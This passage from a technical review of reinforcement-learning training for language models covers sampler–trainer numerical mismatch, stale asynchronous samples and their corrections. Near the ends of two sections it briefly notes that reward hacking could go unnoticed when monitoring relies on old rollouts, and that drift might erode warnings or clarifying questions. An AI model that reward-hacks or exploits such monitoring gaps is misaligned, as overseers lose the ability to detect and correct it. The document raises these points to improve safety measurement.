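A month later, Liu, Li and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) described four failed runs in *When Speed Kills Stability*. They were training Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO to solve problems with tools, using 16 rollouts for each of 64 prompts. Each run learned steadily until its gradients suddenly exploded and the reward fell. The standard fixes didn't help. Some of the runs made only one update per batch, so reuse of old samples couldn't explain the failures, and they suspected the mismatch between the generation and training engines.

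These reports established that the mismatch exists and accompanies collapse, but not whether it causes collapse. A model that is already collapsing might produce text for which the two programs' probabilities differ more.

### Why a small mismatch can build up

Random rounding errors ought to cancel over many updates. Marek and Ryabinin show why part of the mismatch doesn't. Take one position in a response, and let $p_v$ and $q_v$ be the probabilities that the trainer and the sampler give to token $v$. The token's *score*, $s_v=\nabla_\theta\log p_v$, is the change of weights that makes it more likely. If the trainer's own probabilities determined how often each token appeared, the average score would be zero, for the same reason that a baseline drops out of the expected gradient: probabilities always sum to one. But the sampler chooses the tokens, so the average is $\bar s=\sum_v q_v s_v$,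 which generally isn't zero. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so the expected update at this position is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[R\,s]=\mathbb{E}_q[R]\,\bar s+\operatorname{Cov}_q(R,s)$$

where $R$ is the reward or advantage. The covariance carries the learning signal, because it is the only part that depends on which tokens led to which rewards. The first part is the *drift*. Its direction, $\bar s$, is the direction that brings the trainer's probabilities closer to the sampler's, and its size depends only on the average reward.

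If every response earns a reward of 1, the model should learn nothing, because no response is better than any other. Suppose only two tokens are possible, A and B, and the trainer gives A a probability of 0.6 while the sampler gives it 0.7. (Real gaps are usually far smaller.) The score, taken with respect to the log-odds of A, is +0.4 for A and −0.6 for B. These would average to zero if A appeared 60% of the time, but it appears 70% of the time, so the average is 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.6 = +0.1. Training therefore makes A more likely, even though A and B earn the same reward.

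With a fixed sampler, the trainer would stop changing once it reached 0.7. In reinforcement learning, though, the system keeps copying the trainer's weights back to the sampler. If the sampler's error again multiplies the odds of A by the same factor, the sampler will now give A a probability of 0.78. If the trainer then reaches 0.78, the next copy will give 0.85. The error grows with each round because the trainer keeps learning from a biased copy of itself.

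This explains why supervised training on text from a different model, which developers routinely do, is stable even though the mismatch is far larger than any rounding error. The other model does not change while the student learns, so the student eventually converges.

GRPO's group average reduces the drift but doesn't remove it. The advantages for a prompt sum to zero over the whole group, but not at each point in a response. If a model solves a problem half the time, and three quarters of the responses that begin with a certain good step succeed, the average advantage after that step is +0.25 before rescaling. Training then moves the trainer's probabilities toward the sampler's after good steps and away from them after mistakes, whichever token comes next.

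Marek and Ryabinin tested the idea by adding small random changes to the sampler's weights while training Qwen3-1.7B on Countdown, the number puzzle. When they kept copying new weights to the sampler, training was least stable with rewards of 1 and 0 and most stable with group averages. When they never updated the sampler, training was stable only with rewards of 1 and 0. The first result fits the drift explanation, because drift is multiplied by the average reward, which is largest when rewards are never negative. The second involves a different problem, in which repeated penalties push the probabilities of old samples toward zero.

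### Training with the mismatch removed

The best way to test whether mismatch causes collapse is to remove it and change nothing else. The zero-mismatch study introduces VeXact, a sampler whose probabilities match FSDP's to the last bit. VeXact uses the same model code and kernels as the trainer, and it adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size.

They first trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics with one policy-gradient update per batch and no clipping, so that nothing else could hide or distort the effect. The run with vLLM improved until about step 280 and then declined:

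| Run | Training reward | Validation reward (AIME 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, around step 280 | 0.574 | 0.293 |
| vLLM, after the decline | 0.255 | 0.067 |
| VeXact | 0.753 | 0.534 |

Training a 1.7-billion-parameter model was also unstable with vLLM and much more stable with VeXact. This is strong evidence that the mismatch can cause collapse by itself. All the experiments were on mathematics, so it is less certain how quickly collapse happens on other tasks.

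When GRPO makes several updates per batch, the importance ratio needs each token's probability under the old policy. The system can use the probability that the sampler recorded, or the trainer can recompute it from the old weights. Qwen3-1.7B's training reward fell with both methods. With recomputed probabilities, it fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and collapsed to nearly zero after step 1,665. With the sampler's recorded probabilities, it fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. With VeXact, it stayed near 0.93.

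During the first decline with recomputed probabilities, the usual KL monitors stayed almost flat. This is expected because both probabilities in the recomputed ratio come from the trainer, so the monitors measure how far the trainer has moved from its own earlier state but not how far it is from the sampler. Comparing the sampler's recorded probabilities with the trainer's should give a better warning. Qi and colleagues found that the gap between them consistently grew before a run collapsed, though in Thinking Machines Lab's experiment it spiked only at about the time the reward crashed.

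The VeXact team also checked whether updates moved token probabilities in the direction set by the advantages. During the first ten steps of training on grade-school mathematics, they measured each token's probability again after the update. With the ordinary sampler, 17.3% of tokens had moved in the wrong direction, for example becoming less likely after a positive advantage, while none had with VeXact. The zero is surprising, because tokens share weights and an update for one can easily change the probability of another. The comparison still suggests that the mismatch wasted or reversed a good part of each update long before the reward fell.

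### Correcting the update

Yao, Liu and colleagues' remedy is *truncated importance sampling*. It leaves the sampler alone and multiplies each token's update by

$$\min\left(\frac{p(y_t)}{q(y_t)},\,C\right)$$

where both probabilities come from the same weights and $C$ is a cap, often 2 or 3. In the two-token example, the weights are 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 for A and 0.4/0.3 = 1.33 for B. The average score becomes 0.7 × 0.86 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 1.33 × 0.6 = 0, so the drift is gone. A cap of 1.2 would reduce B's weight and bring back about a quarter of the drift.

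A cap is necessary because a few tokens have enormous ratios. Weighting by the exact ratios gives the correct gradient on average, but those few tokens can make the gradient from a single batch nearly useless. In *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the mismatch in a mixture-of-experts model after training. Their upper limit on the gradient's error was more than twenty times as large with exact ratios as with no weighting.

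Fixed caps mostly affect tokens that the model thought unlikely. Yu and colleagues show that the ratio $k$ satisfies

$$k-1=(1-p)(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the log-odds that the two programs give the token. Its spread is almost the same for likely and unlikely tokens. If the trainer's odds are twice the sampler's, the ratio is 1.9 for a token with $p=0.1$ but only 1.01 for one with $p=0.99$. A fixed cap therefore mainly weakens the correction for rare tokens, which PPO's upper clipping limit also reaches first. Their own method tightens the cap as $p$ rises. It had the highest average accuracy of the methods they compared, over five mathematics benchmarks, on each of three mixture-of-experts models.

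*Masked importance sampling* removes tokens or whole responses whose ratios are too large. The ratio for a whole response is the product of its token ratios, so small differences compound. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.002, the product is 7.4, which is over the limit of 3 that Qi and colleagues used. With 100 such tokens, it is 1.2. A mask on the product can therefore remove long responses more often than short ones, as other batch filters do, even when the mismatch per token is the same. Using the geometric mean avoids this because the result is 1.002 at either length. Liu, Li and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2 adopted their version of this mask.

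Experimental results differ on which correction works. Qi and colleagues built a test from 1,460 problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model already solved between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound method should reach nearly 100%. In two training systems, uncorrected GRPO peaked at 73% and 84%, then collapsed. Truncated weights for each token raised the peaks to 82% and 88%, but training still collapsed. Only masking whole responses kept training stable, and it reached 95%, though learning was slow.

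In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) got nearly the opposite result with Qwen3-4B-Base. Truncating each token's weight was the only correction that prevented collapse, and most of the other corrections eventually failed more completely than the uncorrected run. In the VeXact experiments, truncating token weights and rejecting whole responses together came closest to the exact run. So a correction that works in one setup is worth testing again after a change of model or response length.

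*Score centering*, Marek and Ryabinin's own method, removes the drift without ratios. It replaces each token's score $s$ with $s-\bar s$. In the two-token example, the scores become +0.3 for A and −0.7 for B, which average to zero when A appears 70% of the time. The correction doesn't depend on which token the sampler chose, so a rare token can't make it very large.

Computing $\bar s$ exactly would require the sampler's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. For a batch of 1,024 responses of 32,000 tokens, storing these probabilities would take about 20 terabytes. Marek and Ryabinin store only the probabilities of the 128 most likely tokens at each position and fill in the rest from the trainer's probabilities, rescaled so that the full set sums to 1. This worked as well as the full calculation, and training times stayed within 1% of those for the other methods.

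They then compared methods at three levels of noise in the sampler's weights, using a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Truncated importance sampling was stable at the lowest level but collapsed at about step 180 at the middle level and step 40 at the highest. Only score centering, alone or combined with importance weights, did not collapse at the highest level. Training collapsed earlier when the mismatch was larger, as would be expected if the error accumulated steadily.

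Score centering still computes the learning signal from the sampler's choices, which matters little when the sampler and trainer differ only by rounding errors. When the sampler's weights are also many updates old, score centering works better combined with importance weights.

### How much quantization training tolerates

Storing numbers in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, known as *quantization*, makes generation faster but increases the mismatch. Yao, Liu and colleagues first used their correction, truncated importance sampling, to make quantized generation practical. In their talk, quantized generation reduced performance without the correction. With it, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 8-bit rollouts did as well as one trained on corrected 16-bit rollouts, and better than one using uncorrected 16-bit rollouts.

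Marek and Ryabinin tested quantization on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, training on mathematics for 800 steps. They quantized only the sampler, including its cache of intermediate results for the preceding text:

| Sampler | No correction | Masked weights | Truncated weights | Score centering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit floating point (FP8) | 58% | about the same | about the same | about the same |
| FP8, with a 4-bit cache | collapsed within 200 steps | collapsed late | 51% | 52% |
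| 8-bit integers, with a 4-bit cache | below 5% | below 5% | 12% | 30% |

The figures are training accuracy. With plain FP8, the uncorrected run was stable and the corrections didn't help. With the heaviest quantization, score centering did much better than the alternatives, but its 30% was only about half of what the model reached with mild quantization. The correction removes the drift but can't restore the quality of the answers that a heavily quantized sampler produces.

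The stable FP8 run seems hard to reconcile with the VeXact result, where a 30-billion-parameter model collapsed even though its sampler wasn't quantized. Response length may explain part of the difference, since the VeXact run allowed responses of up to 20,480 tokens, while Marek and Ryabinin used short ones. They also suggest that mild mismatch needs more steps to do damage, and cite a Microsoft team that saw runs diverge with 16-bit sampling. If they are right, a run that is stable for 800 steps could still become unstable later.

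Model size and training settings also matter. Li, Zhou and Lan trained Qwen3-0.6B on Countdown for 40 steps with an FP8 sampler, and without correction the model solved only 26.4% of the test problems. It solved 46.5% when corrected with score centering, the same as with on-policy training, and 43.2% with truncated importance sampling. The test had only 64 problems, so the gap between 46.5% and 43.2% may be due to chance. Measured by KL divergence, both corrected models ended about as close to the on-policy models as two separate on-policy runs were to each other. The uncorrected model was nearly 13 times as far away.

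FP8 can therefore work without correction, but the number format alone doesn't determine whether it will. A team would do better to measure the gap on its own model and at its own response lengths.

### Making the two programs agree

The alternative is to shrink the mismatch itself. Qi and colleagues did this by switching both programs from BF16 to FP16, which takes a few lines of code. FP16 rounds more finely, which reduced the mismatch over whole responses by a factor of about 24. In their test, plain importance-weighted training then reached 99%, and the differences between algorithms almost disappeared. FP16 also helped in a 14-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. However, FP16 covers a narrower range of numbers, so small gradients can round to zero unless the trainer scales them up first, and very large models may produce numbers too big for the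 format.

When Qi and colleagues kept the trainer in BF16 and ran the sampler at 32-bit precision, training became fully stable, but generation took almost three times as long. Another approach is to quantize both programs. LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025) reports that the gap between an FP8 sampler and a BF16 trainer grows with the size of a mixture-of-experts model, and that using FP8 for both effectively eliminates the part of the gap caused by quantization.

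*Batch-invariant kernels* always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. An exact match between the sampler and the trainer requires these kernels, and also requires both programs to use the same operations. Thinking Machines Lab achieved such a match with an 8-billion-parameter model. Training collapsed when the mismatch was left uncorrected, with a large spike in the loss around step 318. Training continued smoothly with either importance weighting or an exact match. vLLM's developers matched their sampler to a separate training program by checking every kernel call in both. Over 100 steps, a 1.7-billion-parameter model reached a higher reward with the exact match than without it.

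For mixture-of-experts models, Ma and colleagues record which experts the sampler chose and make the trainer use the same ones. The trainer still computes how much weight each chosen expert gets, so the router continues to learn. Rounding differences remain, but this *router replay* halved the KL divergence between the sampler and the trainer, bringing it close to that of a dense model, and made large disagreements roughly ten times rarer. It also prevented collapse, which had ended one of their GRPO runs at step 120.

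The costs vary widely:

| Remedy | Cost | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated or masked importance sampling | An extra pass through the trainer, about 25% of training cost, unless the system already makes one | Some drift, or fewer responses to learn from |
| Score centering | Within 1% of ordinary training time | Tokens still come from the sampler's distribution |
| FP16 in both programs | No loss of speed | A much smaller mismatch, and a risk of overflow |
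| Batch-invariant kernels | Generation takes about 24% to 62% longer | Nothing, if the trainer matches exactly |
| Router replay | 3.45% slower | Rounding differences outside the router |

The range for batch-invariant kernels comes from two measurements. Thinking Machines Lab's improved version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26, and the version in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) was 34% slower than normal on average. LMSYS recommends its version mainly for debugging, which seems a sensible use for exact training too. A team could run exact training for a few hundred steps to check whether training with a faster correction follows the same path, as the VeXact team did.

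### A numerical problem or an optimization problem?

Qi and colleagues regard the mismatch as fundamentally a problem of precision, but Zhang, Li and colleagues disagree. In their experiments, FP16 wasn't enough to prevent collapse, and the size of the mismatch depended on how training was going. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the mismatch grew and validation accuracy collapsed near step 300, as the gradients were getting noisier. Reducing the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ kept the mismatch small with the same software and number format. They suspect that large, noisy updates move the weights into regions where rounding errors affect the output more.

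Their remedy is to lower the learning rate when responses suddenly become longer. In their runs, the average response grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 around step 100, well before the collapse. They prove that the gradient error is at most proportional to the square of the response length, so tripling the length raises this limit ninefold. The schedule halves the learning rate at a fixed interval, about 1.8 times the number of steps before the surge, until the rate reaches a tenth of its starting value. With this schedule, models with 4 and 8 billion parameters trained stably and reached higher peak accuracy. It adds no computation, but it slows later learning.

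A lower learning rate would also make drift accumulate more slowly. A run with a tenth of the learning rate would have to last about ten times as long to show that the lower rate prevents a collapse instead of postponing it. Zhang, Li and colleagues do note that their slower run didn't look like a stretched version of the faster one, which is some evidence for their view.

Li, Zhou and Lan found that the numerical part of the mismatch stayed roughly constant during training, but they kept their runs to 40 steps so that none of the measurements came from a collapsing model. Their result and the finding that the mismatch grows both fit an account in which rounding starts the problem and training later amplifies it. The VeXact experiments show that removing the numerical differences can be enough to prevent collapse. The learning-rate experiments show that, when those differences remain, the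 size of the updates affects how much harm the differences do. A team can combine the two remedies by reducing the numerical differences and making smaller updates.

### The model that users get

Even with a corrected update, training improves the model as the trainer computes it, while users usually receive answers from an inference engine that computes it differently. Qi and colleagues call this the *deployment gap*. As evidence, they note that their best corrected BF16 run scored 34% on AIME 2024, against 39% with FP16, but slow learning could explain the lower score equally well. When they ran one existing model at three levels of precision, its benchmark scores barely changed, so the choice of engine may have little effect on accuracy once training is over.

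None of these experiments measured refusals, honesty or reward hacking. These are worth measuring because drift acts wherever the two programs disagree, including at points where the reward has no bearing on what the model writes next. If the sampler is slightly more likely to skip a warning or a clarifying question, drift could strengthen that tendency in responses that succeed for other reasons, though nobody seems to have shown this happening.

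A team could test the effect of the mismatch directly by giving every response a reward of 1, without subtracting the group average, and training two copies of the same model, one with the ordinary sampler and one with a sampler that exactly matches the training software. Sampling noise will change both copies a little, but any consistent difference between them would come from the mismatch. Running the safety tests on both copies, with the engine that will serve users, would show whether that difference affects safety-relevant behaviour.

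## Training on samples from older weights

Even if the sampler and the trainer did identical arithmetic, their token probabilities would differ whenever the sampler had older weights. This happens in asynchronous training, where the sampler keeps generating while the trainer updates the model. Asynchronous training removes much of the waiting, but the model learns from responses written by earlier versions of itself. Plain GRPO works only with a limited lag, and that limit shrinks as the learning rate rises. A method with a different loss has trained well on samples from about 400 updates earlier.

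### How one batch comes to hold several versions

In a typical asynchronous system, the sampler puts finished groups of responses into a queue, each labelled with the version of the weights that generated it. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) measures lag as the number of updates the trainer has made since that version. If version 40 generated a group and the trainer uses it at version 46, the lag is 6. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates lag that builds up during generation from lag that builds up while a finished response waits in the queue.

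AReaL, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2025, works this way, and *Relax* (2026) gives its speedup as up to 2.77 times. AReaL limits how old a sample may be and corrects for the remaining lag. As Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, describe its objective, each token contributes

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\pi_{\text{sampler}}}\,\min\big(r_tA,\;\operatorname{clip}(r_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),\qquad r_t=\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}$$

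where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is a recent version of the trainer. The fraction in front corrects for the sampler's age, and clipping limits only how far the policy moves from the recent version. If the program clipped relative to an old sampler instead, some tokens would be past the limit before the trainer had used them once.

Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025), in *PipelineRL*, send new weights to the sampler after every update, without waiting for responses to finish. The sampler pauses briefly, loads the weights and continues each response where it stopped. Version 100 might write the opening of a long solution and version 130 its end, so the earliest tokens lag most. The largest lag is about

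$$g_{\max}=\left\lceil \frac{t_{\text{gen}}}{t_{\text{train}}}\right\rceil$$

where $t_{\text{gen}}$ is the longest time a response takes and $t_{\text{train}}$ is the time per update.

The PipelineRL experiments trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics for 1,000 updates. PipelineRL reached the same reward about twice as fast as a conventional system that generated enough responses for 32 updates at a time, although the conventional system's speed was partly estimated from smaller measurements. The conventional system diverged with 64 updates per round. PipelineRL's oldest tokens lagged by about 50 updates, more than in any stable conventional run. But most of its tokens were much newer, and its data stayed about as close to the current policy as in a conventional run with 8 updates per round.

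### Why agent tasks make the lag worse

If an agent's run takes 40 minutes and the trainer updates the weights every two minutes, the weights that generated the start of the run are 20 updates old by the end. Much of the 40 minutes may go to compiling code or waiting for tests, which faster generation doesn't shorten.

Old samples can also be more misleading in agent tasks. *Regularized Score Centering* (Bai, Ye and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with Crafter, a survival game. Gathering a resource is valuable only if the agent uses it later. If the old policy rarely used what it gathered, its runs make gathering look pointless, even when the current policy would use the resource well. Reweighting the token for the gathering action can't fix this, because the reward reflects what the old policy did next.

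The method penalizes KL divergence from the sampler's policy, which keeps the trained policy close to the one that generated the runs it learns from. With equally frequent weight transfers, the penalty changed final accuracy on mathematics by less than one percentage point but substantially raised scores in Crafter. The two experiments also used different models, so the task may not explain the whole difference. Combined with truncated importance weights, the penalty gave the best final results on all six agent tasks tested.

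### Lag and learning rate

The number of updates is only a rough measure of lag, because a policy that changes slowly stays close to its earlier versions. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied the learning rate and the number of updates between weight transfers while training Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on mathematics. They used plain GRPO with no correction for lag. Both models collapsed after the same number of updates:

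| Updates between transfers | Learning rate $10^{-6}$ | $5\times10^{-7}$ | $2\times10^{-7}$ | $10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Training was stable when the interval multiplied by the learning rate was at most $1.6\times10^{-6}$, and it collapsed when the product was at least $3.2\times10^{-6}$. Doubling the interval therefore requires roughly halving the learning rate. Among the runs that collapsed, the time to collapse depended only on the learning rate, at least as far as the measurements can show. (They dated each collapse by the first transferred version that performed badly, so the times are only as precise as the interval.)

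Unstable runs of the larger model could improve before they collapsed. With 32 updates between transfers and a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, that model collapsed after 320 updates, while at $8\times10^{-8}$ it was still stable after about 1,400. A short trial may not distinguish these two settings.

### Separating age from arithmetic

In a real system, the sampler's weights are old and its arithmetic differs too. Li, Zhou and Lan separate these causes by running the trainer's software on the sampler's old weights, $\theta_{\text{old}}$. For a token $y_t$ that the sampler drew with probability $q$, the total error in log-probability is exactly

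$$\log\frac{p_\theta(y_t)}{q(y_t)}=\underbrace{\log\frac{p_\theta(y_t)}{p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t)}}_{\text{policy lag}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t)}{q(y_t)}}_{\text{numerical discrepancy}}$$

with every probability conditional on the same preceding text. Suppose the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.20, the trainer's software gives 0.21 with the same weights, and the current weights give 0.30. The total error is 0.405, of which 0.357 is lag and 0.049 is numerical discrepancy.

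The numerical discrepancy stayed near 0.02 per token, or about 2% of the token's probability, during training with an 8-bit sampler. But the lag grew about a hundredfold over 40 steps when the sampler kept its initial weights.

The lag grows because the trainer moves, and it then affects how the trainer moves next. Let $\Delta_k$ be the distance in weights between trainer and sampler after $k$ updates, $g_k$ the correct gradient and $\eta$ the learning rate. Then

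$$\Delta_{k+1}=\Delta_k+\eta\,(g_k+b_k),\qquad b_k\approx -M\Delta_k$$

where $b_k$ is the bias that remains after any correction. The matrix $M$ describes how this bias depends on the distance. In some directions the bias pushes the trainer further from the sampler, which makes the next bias larger. Copying the new weights to the sampler sets $\Delta$ back to zero.

A comparison of two corrections shows the feedback. Score centering, which removes drift, moved the weights further than importance weighting did. If the bias were constant in size, this extra movement would grow in proportion to the learning rate times the number of steps. It grew faster, and adding the quadratic term that feedback predicts improved the fit from an $R^2$ of 0.90 to 0.987.

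### When importance weights stop working

When importance weights are very unequal, a few tokens dominate the average. The *effective sample size* is the number of fresh samples that would give an equally precise estimate. As a share of a batch of $N$ tokens with weights $w_i$, it is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{N\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If nine old tokens each have an importance weight of 0.5 and a tenth has 5.5, the effective sample size is about 3.1, so the ten old tokens are worth about three fresh ones. Capping the importance weights at 2 reduces the tenth token's share of the total weight from the correct 55% to 31%.

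On Qwen3-1.7B, the effective sample size fell below one half at step 11. By then the ratios had spread so widely that capping them biased the updates, and that bias carried over into the next lag. The model began to diverge from on-policy training at the same step, and by step 30 its KL divergence from an on-policy model was 152 times that between two separate on-policy runs. The threshold of one half is based mainly on this model and one task, so other setups may need a different one.

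Li, Zhou and Lan compared corrections on Qwen3-0.6B, training it on the Countdown number puzzle for 40 steps. The sampler kept its initial weights throughout. The KL column again uses the gap between two on-policy runs as its unit:

| Training method | Test accuracy | KL from on-policy training |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 46.5% | 1 |
| None (untrained model) | 8.2% | not measured |
| Uncorrected policy gradient | 0.2% | 345 |
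| Score centering | 12.2% | 32 |
| Importance sampling | 20.9% | 4.5 |
| Importance sampling with centering | 32.0% | 2.1 |

Without a correction, training left the model worse than it started. Score centering had matched on-policy accuracy when the only problem was an 8-bit sampler, but it did poorly here. One reason is that it keeps the full penalty on a token with a negative advantage even after the token has become less likely, which pushes its probability down further. Importance sampling reduces the penalty in this case. If the token had a probability of 0.10 when it was sampled and has 0.02 now, the penalty gets a fifth of its original weight, because the current policy would generate the token a fifth as often.

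Even the best correction in the table scored 14.5 points below on-policy training. Part of that gap may come from the data. An untrained model that solves 8% of the puzzles provides few correct answers to learn from, and reweighting can't add more.

### Correcting the lag and refreshing the sampler

Their own method, the *discrepancy-lag correction*, treats the two errors separately. It weights each token by its lag ratio, $\rho_t=p_\theta(y_t)/p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t)$, and clips that ratio. It then uses centering to remove the drift from the numerical discrepancy. The update is

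$$\sum_t A_t\,\big(m_t\,\rho_t\,s_t-C_t\big)$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage and $s_t$ the token's score. The factor $m_t$ is 0 for clipped tokens and 1 for the rest, and $C_t$ is the sampler's average of $m\rho s$ at that point in the text. When the effective sample size of the lag ratios falls below one half, the system copies the trainer's weights to the sampler.

Clipping has to use the sampler's weights as its reference. PPO ended at 0.0% on Qwen3-0.6B when the clipping instead used the trainer's weights from before each batch. That version limits how far the policy moves during the current batch, regardless of how old the samples are.

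On Qwen3-1.7B, three runs with the full correction averaged 51.9% accuracy, compared with 57.6% for on-policy training and 33.4% for the untrained model. Each needed only one extra weight transfer in 40 steps. Without these transfers, two of three runs fell below the untrained model's accuracy and produced answers only about 26 tokens long.

The usual KL measurement missed these collapses because it used text from the old sampler. If the trainer learns to begin its answers with a token that the old sampler almost never writes, then almost none of the text used for training or for measuring KL covers what the trainer would write after that token. The failure was visible in the trainer's own responses. At the collapses, about 90% of their KL divergence from the initial model came from tokens that the initial model gave a probability below 0.1%, compared with at most 14% before. After a weight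 transfer, the sampler writes such responses itself, so they receive rewards and training can correct them.

The evidence for refreshing the sampler is stronger than for the rest of the method. Importance sampling with centering did about as well as the full method on Qwen3-0.6B (32.0% against 31.7%) and slightly better in single runs on Qwen3-8B (51.8% against 49.6%). The experiments did not include that combination on Qwen3-1.7B, where the full method did best.

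The correction also made each step take 113 seconds, compared with 50 for on-policy training. About 19 of those seconds came from an unnecessary calculation, and the answers were so short that there was little generation time to save. The experiment therefore shows that old samples can be usable, but it doesn't show that using them this way saves time.

### Methods that accept old samples

Ritter and colleagues take a different approach with OAPL, a method that uses no importance weights. Its goal is a high reward with a small KL divergence from the sampler's policy. The best policy for this goal multiplies each response's probability under the sampler by a factor that depends on its reward, as with the KL penalty in the section on reward hacking. OAPL trains toward that factor directly by minimizing

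$$\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{sampler}}(y_i\mid x)}-\big(r_i-\hat V(x)\big)\right)^2,\qquad \hat V(x)=\beta\log\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}e^{r_i/\beta}$$

Suppose two of eight responses are correct and $\beta=1$. Then $\hat V$ is about 0.36, and the loss is smallest when each correct response is 1.9 times as likely as it was under the sampler and each wrong one 0.7 times. Once a correct response passes 1.9, the loss pulls it back. (In practice, they use different values of $\beta$ in the two formulas.)

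A 4-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model trained on competition mathematics with 50 updates between weight transfers outperformed one trained using GRPO with importance sampling, whose samples were at most one update old. Training also remained stable with 100 updates between transfers.

For code, they generated eight responses per prompt from a 14-billion-parameter model, dropped the prompts with no correct response, and trained for about 400 updates before generating again. After a second round, the model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, which was trained with GRPO from the same starting point. Their model used about 200,000 samples, compared with DeepCoder's 650,000. They chose the best of four checkpoints, and their measured score for DeepCoder was below its published 60.6%, so the sample savings are more convincing than the small lead in accuracy.

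Yao, Chen and colleagues, whose off-policy reading of GRPO came up in the section on batch selection, start from a similar goal. For any two responses to the same prompt, the best policy satisfies

$$r_1-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_t(y_1)}=r_2-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi_t(y_2)}$$

where $\pi_t$ is the current policy and $\tau$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. One gradient step toward this condition, summed over all pairs in a group, gives the basic update of GRPO without clipping or rescaling, whichever policy wrote the responses.

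This derivation doesn't guarantee that repeated updates on old samples are safe, because the reference $\pi_t$ moves with every update and the policy can keep moving away from the sampler. OAPL keeps the sampler as its reference until the next transfer, which gives each round a fixed target. This difference probably explains much of OAPL's stability.

In experiments by Yao, Chen and colleagues, the basic update without clipping collapsed on old samples. With clipping, training went equally well with and without importance weights. They conclude that clipping matters much more than importance sampling. They clipped relative to the version that generated the samples, so tokens inside the usual limits had weights between 0.8 and 1.2, and removing those weights changed little. Their conclusion is therefore compatible with the Countdown results. Much wider limits sped up learning in most settings,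 but not when all the data came from the initial model.

OAPL's 400 updates and the failures within 40 steps on Countdown don't directly contradict each other, because OAPL has a different loss and its models could already solve many of their training problems, whereas Qwen3-0.6B began at 8.2%. Learning rates don't seem to explain OAPL's tolerance of older samples. Its mathematics runs used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ with 50 updates between transfers. The product of these two numbers is about 16 times as large as the one at which plain GRPO collapsed for Song and colleagues, though the comparison is rough because the models and problems differed.

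### What accuracy leaves out

Some of these studies measured more than accuracy. Entropy collapsed with GRPO but not with OAPL, and the model trained with OAPL solved more problems than the one trained with GRPO when given up to 256 attempts. None of the studies reports results on refusals, honesty or reward hacking.

Two models with nearly the same score can differ greatly in the probabilities they give to text. On Qwen3-8B with an old sampler, score centering reached 51.4% on Countdown, and importance sampling with centering reached 51.8%. But score centering's KL divergence from on-policy training was 89 times the gap between two on-policy runs, compared with 2.9 times for importance sampling with centering. Li, Zhou and Lan ran each method only once at this size, and KL divergence doesn't measure whether the difference would matter to a user.

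Importance weighting could also make it harder to recover a good behaviour that the model has nearly lost. If the probability of a token in a correct response has fallen to a hundredth of what it was, the token gets only a hundredth of its original weight (Chen, Ban and Hsieh, 2026, *ReSPO*). Old rollouts with useful clarifying questions that the current model rarely asks would therefore do little to bring the habit back. ReSPO keeps more weight on such responses, but the paper tested it on mathematics.

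Lag also delays monitoring. Bai and colleagues found that rewards from an old sampler can hide a decline that tests of the current model reveal. Reward hacking could go unnoticed in the same way, since rollouts from 50 updates ago show only how the model behaved then. Running a small set of safety prompts on the current weights every few updates would avoid this delay and require far less generation than returning to fully synchronous training.

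## Changing the sampling temperature and the token cut-off

Inference software can adjust the model's probabilities before picking a token, so even with the newest weights and exact arithmetic, the sampler can draw from a different distribution than the one used in the trainer's calculations. A low temperature makes likely tokens even likelier, and a cut-off removes unlikely ones. These settings affect which answers the model tries during training. If the trainer doesn't correct for them, they can also make the model more or less certain regardless of which answers were right. In one experiment where the trainer didn't correct for a cut-off, accuracy fell from 46% to zero within 50 steps. No published study seems to have measured how the training temperature affects refusals or the discovery of reward hacks.

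### What the two settings do

The network gives each possible next token $v$ a raw score, its *logit* $z_v$. Exponentiating the logits and dividing by their total gives the probabilities $p_v$. Sampling at *temperature* $T$ first divides every logit by $T$, so the sampler draws from

$$q_v=\frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_w e^{z_w/T}}=\frac{p_v^{1/T}}{\sum_w p_w^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 changes nothing. Lower temperatures concentrate probability on the likeliest tokens, and higher ones spread it out.

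*Top-p* sampling keeps the likeliest tokens, in order, until their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.95. *Top-k* sampling keeps the $k$ likeliest. If $S$ is the set of kept tokens, the sampler draws from

$$q_v=\frac{p_v}{\sum_{w\in S}p_w}\ \text{ for } v\in S,\qquad q_v=0\ \text{ otherwise}$$

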